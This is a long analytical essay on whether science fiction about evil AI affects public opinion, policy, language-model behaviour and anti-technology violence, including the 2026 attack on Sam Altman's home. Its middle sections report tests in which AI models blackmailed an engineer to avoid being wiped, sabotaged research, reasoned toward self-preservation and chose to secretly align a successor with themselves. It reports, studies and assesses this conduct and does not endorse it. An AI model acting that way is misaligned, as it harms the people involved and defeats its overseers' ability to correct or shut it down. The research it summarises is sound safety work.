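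Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

Young and Carpenter conclude that films about evil AI probably have little effect on what most people think. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a phrase or a reminder has little immediate effect. It could not measure the effect of decades of films, because it had no comparison group of Americans who grew up without them. The result for fans is also uncertain, because people choose how much science fiction to watch, and those who watch a lot may differ from everyone else in other ways. The effect of question order is better evidence, since participants did not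 choose the order, but that effect appeared in only a small part of the sample.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned the same Americans more than once to track how their opinions changed (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). People who followed technology news became more favourable to AI. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology.

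Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage shapes how people interpret the films. In 2020, the year of their survey, 55 percent of the coverage they examined presented AI as progress and 33 percent as something that might run out of control. In an earlier experiment they describe, support for AI was lowest among people who saw pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet with a text about AI getting out of control, and highest among those who saw pictures of friendly robots with a text about progress. If this is right, the old films may matter more in years when the news about AI is bad.

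*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on non-experts is complex and depends heavily on context.

### Easier to imagine the worst

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) suggests that films may affect what people can picture more than what they expect. It draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. None was studying science or technology, and 45 said they did not like science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they thought would happen.

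Students easily described bad futures, including wars against robots and machine dictatorships. About a third of the students just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare or more security. Students did not usually treat the films as forecasts, but they tended to think that milder versions of the same problems might be real.

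Vicsek and Pinter blame the difference on a lack of positive stories, and worry that people who cannot picture a good future with AI will not work towards one. The lack of such stories may be part of the cause, but disaster is also easier to describe than contentment on almost any subject. Far more readers of Dante know the *Inferno* than the *Paradiso*. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same students about a technology that films have mostly ignored, and see whether they still described bad futures more vividly than good ones.

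### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

A much larger study has tested the complaint that doomsday talk distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

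Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

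Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as would be expected if the headlines had distracted them. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

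This is good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary readers forget about job losses or bias, but it is weaker evidence about politics. Participants could give every risk a high score on the three main measures, whereas a parliament that devotes a month to one bill has less time for others. The study also used five headlines rather than years of coverage, and none of them was fiction. Ball could therefore still be right that interviewers and legislators give extinction too much of their time.

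### What Biden watched at Camp David

Researchers can rarely run experiments on politicians, so claims about how stories affect them usually rely on later accounts. The best-known recent example is that of President Joe Biden, who signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, reported for the Associated Press that he had spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

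Fortune (2023) turned this into a claim that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The political scientist Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected headlines from six other outlets. According to the AV Club's, Biden apparently started to take AI seriously after seeing the film. None of the stories added any information about the order beyond what was in the original report. Much the same happened in 1932, when newspapers all over America printed a story about a robot that shot its inventor.

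Drezner is right that the original report gives the film a very small role. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software turn three seconds of somebody's voice into an invented conversation. The order's guidance on labelling AI-generated content deals with fakes like these. Its requirement that companies share safety test results with the government is more relevant to a threat like the Entity, but it built on voluntary commitments that companies had already made.

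Reed was in the room, so he is a good witness to what Biden watched and perhaps to how he reacted. But his remark was half a joke, and he said the concern came before the film. He did not say that anyone changed the order because of it. Comparing a draft from before that weekend with a later one would give much better evidence. IGN's headline, which Drezner also lists, said only that Biden was more worried after seeing the film, which is about as much as Reed's words can support.

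### How a model might learn to play the villain

Some AI researchers worry that language models could pick up bad behaviour from what they read, as Radius did in Helena's library.

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. The pretraining text includes plot summaries of *2001* and *The Terminator*, as well as safety researchers' papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. In a March 2025 essay, Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking David Thorstad criticised, warned that if a model learns to predict that powerful AIs behave badly, it may behave badly itself once somebody tells it that it is a powerful AI. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment. In Transformer's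 *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he describes it as still "pretty hypothetical".

Stories about hostile machines could influence an AI model's behaviour in at least two ways. The model might recognise a situation as the opening of a familiar kind of story and continue it as such stories usually go. Or it might learn the general claim that AIs resist being switched off, and apply that claim to itself. If the model understood that the situation was real, it might stop in the first case but would have no reason to in the second.

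### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four small language models that had the same design but had learned from different text about AI:

1. The unfiltered model learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), nearly all of it ordinary web text.
2. The filtered model learned from the same amount, but without most documents that discussed AI or mentioned hostile non-human characters such as HAL. This removed about 9 percent of the text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the rest.
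3. The "bad AI" model learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents in which AIs misbehave.
4. The "good AI" model learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents in which AIs face the same choices and behave well.

They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. One scenario came from *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 designs its own successor. The model had to choose between making the successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over.

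The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for the scenarios with matching documents, after post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AI | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good AI | 9 | 6 | 9 |

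The clearest result is that training on documents about well-behaved AIs greatly improved models' behavior, even in scenarios the documents did not cover. The improvement persisted after post-training. The training also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. The bad AI model chose the misaligned action 51 percent of the time, which might be no more than chance, since random guessing would give 50 percent. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad documents only towards the end of pretraining, the figure rose to 67 percent, and to 74 percent when they added them at the very end. Those results are well above chance, so text about misbehaving AIs can make a model more misaligned, at least if it comes late in pretraining.

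After post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about bad AIs surprisingly did better than the unfiltered one, at 21 percent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that thorough exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. The models trained on the bad documents late remained worse than the unfiltered one, at 42 and 43 percent. More stories about evil machines therefore do not necessarily make a model behave worse.

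The comparison that matters for existing stories is between the unfiltered and filtered models, because only the unfiltered one was trained on what people really write about AI. The 14-point gap looks substantial, but some of it may come from the way the test works. The researchers presented every scenario twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 percent. The unfiltered model was the most prone to favour an option because of its position, which would pull its score towards 50. The researchers also could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

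Good post-training may achieve as much as good documents do. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two publicly available models of about the same size whose makers had not used the special documents. With the same instruction, OLMo-2 chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time and OLMo-3 chose it 13 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in many other ways.

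These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the artificial documents included imitation research papers, news reports and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film summaries. To test stories alone, the researchers rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and dependable AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, an AI companion. Models given these novels did much worse on the test than models given the targeted documents. One likely reason is that a novel devotes most of its words to other characters, scenery and plot. Another is that being a good friend has little to do with whether to deceive one's developers.

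### Teaching Claude with stories

Stories worked better in Anthropic's experiments on larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of the company's models had resorted to blackmail in tests. In one test, a model learns from emails that its company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the person responsible, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the plan.

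The researchers suspected that the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. Its post-training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which had not prepared it to act on its own with access to a company's email. They thought it had probably learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

A related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, gave this some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and under other names it seemed to rely on what it had learned about AIs in general.

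Kutasov and colleagues then had a model write stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail. The researchers trained one model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, and a control model on the conversations alone. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries and handle self-criticism well, often in situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation. These reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

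This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that other stories caused the problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The researchers did not test the cause, which would have required removing the science fiction from pretraining. The 19 percent figure also does not show how much the stories contributed, because the same mixture included the documents about the constitution.

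The results do not really contradict the disappointing ones from the rewritten novels. Anthropic's stories explained why the AI acted as it did, often by narrating its thoughts, and its models were much more capable. The tests were also different. The blackmail scenario is itself a short story in which the model can play the villain, so training on fiction may prepare a model especially well for it.

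### Other explanations

Some of the most effective training in *Teaching Claude Why* used no stories. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a temptation like the one in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI gives careful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. These conversations also did best on separate, broader checks, where training on scenarios like the test had not helped.

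This suggests that the model lacked something more general than better science fiction. Training can also easily improve a test score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A few million words of stories meant to improve a model's behavior may therefore not protect it in situations that no one has tested.

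The same misbehaviour has at least three other explanations. One is that developers accidentally reward it, for instance by giving a model tasks on which cheating earns a higher score. Kutasov and colleagues think this did not cause the blackmail, because models behaved better as this kind of training went on. But they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

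Another explanation is that the model infers that blackmail would serve its goal. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that it cannot do so if it is decommissioned, and that it should therefore use the affair. This is Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. The model may have learned the argument from its training data, but a capable planner could also reach it unaided. But the AI's name affected the results, and it should not matter much if the model is only planning.

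Models could also have learned misaligned behavior from text about people, much as Radius said he learned from history. The web has many accounts of people lying, making threats and clinging to power, and filtering out stories about HAL does not remove them. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI, yet it still chose the misaligned action in 31 percent of the scenarios with matching documents and 22 percent of the others. Some of those choices were probably guesses, but they are still a reason to doubt that stories about AI are the only source of the problem.

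These explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, researchers would need to train a large model on everything except stories and arguments about AI, then test whether it still blackmailed Kyle. The models that Tice and colleagues built are too small for this test.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a document originally written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned". Since developers have not generally kept HAL and Skynet out of the training text, this suggests that stories alone do not have a strong effect on whether models become hostile.

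The experiments also give novelists and safety researchers little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked far better than removing all mention of AI from the text, and developers can add them without anyone else's cooperation. Many of the most useful documents described an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it, so their writers need to know what terrible things an AI might do.

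## Kaczynski's readers and violence against AI companies, 2011 to 2026

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on people who commit violence, so to judge whether a text contributed to an attack, they have to rely on what the attacker read, wrote and said, and on what a court later established. This evidence shows that several violent people since 2011 had read Kaczynski, but most of them had different aims from his. The man accused of the best-known attack on an AI company feared extinction by AI, and he named people other than Kaczynski as his influences.

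### The Mexican bombers

Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS), roughly "Individualists Tending towards the Wild", began sending bombs to scientists in Mexico in April 2011. UnHerd quotes Fleming's judgment that the group picked up where Kaczynski had left off. ITS and its offshoots have since claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece, and many more in Mexico.

According to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, ITS's early stance on technology was very similar to Kaczynski's, and the group copied his practice of sending bombs by mail. But it also embraced a nihilism that he did not share. "The masses deserve no special consideration," the group wrote, and it denied any difference between innocent and guilty people. Kaczynski killed people too, but he said he did it for human freedom and hoped that a revolution would follow. ITS had little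 reason to share that goal, since it cared nothing for the masses.

ITS has falsely claimed responsibility for several murders in the United States, so its statements are poor evidence of how much it has done.

### What the far right borrowed

Eco-fascists want to protect nature, which they associate with white identity, at the expense of people they consider inferior. Many admire Kaczynski. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), published by the ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, traces his place in this subculture and on the wider far right.

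Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in July 2011, plagiarised Kaczynski's manifesto in his own. A Norwegian court sentenced him in 2012 to a form of detention that judges can extend for as long as they think he is dangerous. The man who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 copied Kaczynski's criticisms of leftists. A state court sentenced him to life without parole in 2023, and federal prosecutors have sought the death penalty in a separate case.

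The Buffalo attacker's use of those passages on leftists had nothing to do with computers. Both men chose victims for far-right reasons, and neither attacked the technological system. Kaczynski, writing from prison, called himself an "adversary" of eco-fascists and dismissed Nazism as a "kook ideology".

His far-right admirers have understood him in part, however. Many of them are accelerationists, who hope, as Kaczynski did, to bring down the existing order by making its conflicts worse. Unlike him, they want to replace it with a white state.

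Two self-described eco-fascists carried out a deadly attack on a mosque in San Diego in 2026. In their manifesto they also complained about AI-generated junk and Vice President JD Vance's links to the data company Palantir, according to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*. The Threat's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* reports that they called themselves "sons of Tarrant", after the man who murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch in 2019. AI was probably a secondary grievance, since they attacked Muslims and not a technology company.

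### Mangione's review

Luigi Mangione shot dead Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. Ma and Gerut (2024), in *The man held in connection with the UnitedHealthcare CEO's killing*, reported that he had given Kaczynski's manifesto four stars in an online review in January 2024. He wrote that Kaczynski was violent and belonged in prison, but that many of his predictions had proved prescient.

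Mangione was harsher in his private notebook. In a passage that ABC17 News quotes, he called attacks like Kaczynski's "counter-productive" because ordinary people "focus on the act/atrocities themselves, and dismiss his ideas". He wrote that indiscriminate killing had turned Kaczynski from a revolutionary into a terrorist. Mangione seems to have concluded that he should choose a single victim whom the public would not mourn.

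Mangione's motive differed from Kaczynski's. Prosecutors said he aimed to abolish the health insurance industry. His lawyers describe a back injury in 2022, unending pain, depression and then an obsession with the healthcare system, in a memorandum reported by CBS News' *Mangione's lawyers seek 25-year sentence for fatal shooting of UnitedHealthcare CEO*. Defence lawyers have an obvious reason to emphasise pain over politics, but both sides agree that he blamed the healthcare system.

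Mangione pleaded guilty on 14 August 2026 to two federal stalking charges and admitted the killing. A federal judge is due to sentence him on 18 December and could give him life, but his lawyers have asked for no more than 25 years, according to Daily Sabah's *Mangione seeks maximum 25-year sentence for CEO killing*. He also faces a murder charge in New York's state court, where his lawyers argue that the federal plea rules out a second prosecution. The state judge will hear arguments on 10 December, according to Radar Online's *Luigi Mangione's Lawyers Make New Double Jeopardy Push* (2026).

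In his letter to the federal court, Mangione wrote that he was "certainly not a hero". Many people had treated him as one, and online donors gave his defence fund more than $1.6 million.

### Two arrests in April 2026

In April 2026 police in Rome arrested an Italian Instagram influencer who promoted a radical return to nature. elDiarioAR reports that the authorities accuse the influencer of planning a series of anti-technology attacks inspired by Kaczynski. If they are right, this is the 2026 case with the motive closest to Kaczynski's. No verdict has been reported.

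The other arrest took place in San Francisco on 10 April. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They say he then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. The fire damaged a gate and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

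Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. His lawyer says that prosecutors inflated a vandalism case and that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No conviction has been reported in either case, so his intention to kill remains an allegation.

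His beliefs are better documented than the alleged crime, because journalists had interviewed him in January for a podcast about AI. He told Longview Investigations that AI as capable as people would probably end the human race. He said he was drawn in by the arguments of Yudkowsky and two other prominent campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, and that their opponents mostly lacked good answers. The interviewer found him earnest and cogent. This is consistent with the lawyer's account, since a person's mental state can change a great deal in ten weeks.

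This was a fear of extinction by AI, which is different from Kaczynski's complaint. Kaczynski would have wanted to destroy industrial society even if its machines had been safe, because he thought it deprived people of freedom and purpose. A treaty that stopped the most dangerous research could in principle satisfy somebody who fears only extinction.

The violence Moreno-Gama mentioned was Mangione's. Before the interview, Moreno-Gama had told a reporter in a private message that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". In the interview, he said he disagreed with what Mangione had done but found it interesting that many people could excuse it. His connection to Kaczynski through tactics is therefore thin. Mangione read Kaczynski and decided that the public would forgive a more selective killer, and Moreno-Gama, a later suspect, noticed that part of the public had forgiven Mangione.

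### The name from *Dune*

Several outlets reported that Moreno-Gama had taken his online name from the Butlerian Jihad against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, but they differ on the exact name. Longview Investigations gives it as "Butlerian Jihad", while the same interviewer's longer article in The Free Press gives "Butlerian Jihadist", as does The Decoder, citing the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Two of these reports come from one interviewer, but Weiss-Blatt's account supports them, so the reference is very probably genuine.

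The name shows that he knew the story and liked the comparison, but it is poor evidence that the novel persuaded him of anything. When he explained how he came to fear AI, he named campaigners and their arguments. Herbert's novel also describes a different danger, which comes from the people who own the machines.

### Counting the extremists

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism. According to GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), he finds hostility to technology among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Their reasons for attacking technology differ, but they all regard it as one huge machine whose parts hold up the rest of society, so they see no point in reforming it. This view is very close to Kaczynski's idea of the technological system.

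Jordyn Abrams, the George Washington University researcher who wrote the GNET article, distinguishes extremists who aim only to destroy technology, or one kind of it, from those who add technology to an existing list of enemies. The San Diego attackers fit the second description. The accused in Rome and the accused in San Francisco both fit the first, although the Rome suspect allegedly followed Kaczynski and the San Francisco suspect feared AI in particular. Anyone trying to prevent violence would probably want to separate these two motives, because an enforceable limit on AI might calm someone who fears AI but would do little to calm a follower of Kaczynski.

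Abrams also cites a 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. The association does not show that the fear causes the support. People who distrust companies and governments may be more likely both to fear what those institutions build and to approve of violence against them. Losing a job could have the same two effects.

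The finding also concerns approval of violence, and almost everyone who tells a researcher that violence can be justified will never commit any. People who fear technology may also be worried about surveillance or their jobs rather than extinction. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, but measuring support for violence, would be better evidence of cause.

There have been too few attacks so far to reveal much about their causes. In another 2026 case, somebody fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note against data centres, which suggests a local grievance. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) includes among its cases the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. But the dead included a landlord, a border patrol agent and members of the group itself. Fear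 of AI may have helped hold the group together, but it does not readily explain those killings.

### Who is to blame for the fear

After the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Weiss-Blatt told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower turns to extreme action. Garry's List, a partisan website, called the violence "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology".

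Others blame the industry. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, shows policymakers a slide of quotations from technology executives. He told elDiarioAR that nobody needs an extremist theorist to radicalise people, because the executives already do it quite effectively. Altman has said he expects really bad things to happen because of the technology, while describing the change as inevitable. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think such talk of inevitability can make people desperate. Researchers also worry that people are losing lawful ways to object, and mention President Trump's 2025 order meant to block state laws on AI.

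The two accusations overlap, since executives have warned of extinction too, but they are about different mistakes. Campaigners who warn of a catastrophe usually add that people can still prevent it. An executive who calls the technology unstoppable implies that voting and protest are useless. Somebody would probably have to believe both the warning and the claim of inevitability before violence looked like the only option left. This is plausible, but it rests on expert opinion, and nobody has measured it. In the Altman case, the suspect's account supports Weiss-Blatt's accusation better, because he said campaigners had convinced him and did not mention executives.

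The campaigners, including Yudkowsky, condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public forum over two years, none of them an explicit call for violence, and had no role in the group. Garry's List says he held six "community roles" there. Both may be right, because "roles" on the chat service Discord are labels that a forum can let members choose.

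Stop AI, a separate protest group, said that he had joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. In November 2025, callers told the police that one of Stop AI's own co-founders had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place. Stop AI says it removed the co-founder that year, and in April 2026 he was still missing. PauseAI had earlier expelled both of Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law in their protests, but this also ended whatever influence it had over them.

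American law clearly distinguishes warnings from incitement. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. None of the statements critics quote from these campaigners comes close to incitement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, not that individuals attack anyone, but an angry reader might not observe that distinction.

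Weiss-Blatt's complaint is moral, so the law does not settle it. People bear some responsibility for consequences they can foresee, and campaigners can now foresee that a very few listeners may become violent. But if that were enough to require silence, nobody could warn of any grave danger, including a real one. It is more reasonable to ask those who give such warnings to state their uncertainty and explain why violence would make things worse. Abrams asks for a discussion based on facts instead of fear, which is good advice but hard to apply here, because a researcher who honestly puts the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent will frighten people however soberly he says it.

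Lubrano thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and that dismissing today's critics could have the same result. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that peaceful protest gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Both claims are reasonable, but Sizemore has an interest in making hers, and the suspect had found two such groups before the attack.

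### A few premises from the Unabomber

In November 2026, after Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of Kaczynski's letters spread widely online because he had predicted in it that AI would end human-centred mathematics. The political theorist Paul Sagar mentions this in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (2026), where he blames a style of thought for the violence. He compares Kaczynski, a mathematics prodigy, with Mangione, who had two degrees in computer science. Both came to think that humans were badly adapted to modern technology and decided that the answer was to kill. Sagar concedes that success in science does not destine anyone for political murder, but he argues that a worldview "only a few premises away" from Kaczynski's has gone seriously wrong.

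Some evidence suggests a connection with technical education. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists. Sagar is also right to distrust anyone who reasons his way to murder without doubting the reasoning. A person who reaches that conclusion has much better grounds for thinking he is mistaken than for acting on it.

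The distance in premises is a poor test, however, because a single premise can separate a decent view from a monstrous one. Bill Joy and Ole Martin Moen accepted parts of Kaczynski's analysis but abhorred what he did. They rejected the premises that mattered, such as his view that destroying industrial society was worth the many deaths it would cause. Jacques Ellul, from whom Kaczynski took his idea of the technological system, was a Christian who criticized the worship of efficiency, and hardly a rationalist of the kind Sagar has in mind. Kaczynski himself wanted revenge years before he wrote the manifesto.

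To justify attacking an executive, someone who believes that AI may kill everyone must also assume, at a minimum, that the attack would reduce the danger and that nothing lawful could. The first assumption is very doubtful, because the company would appoint a successor, its rivals would carry on, and the public might turn against the cause. Moreno-Gama seems to have doubted it too. When the interviewer asked in January whether somebody should kill Altman, he answered that one person would not make much of a dent.
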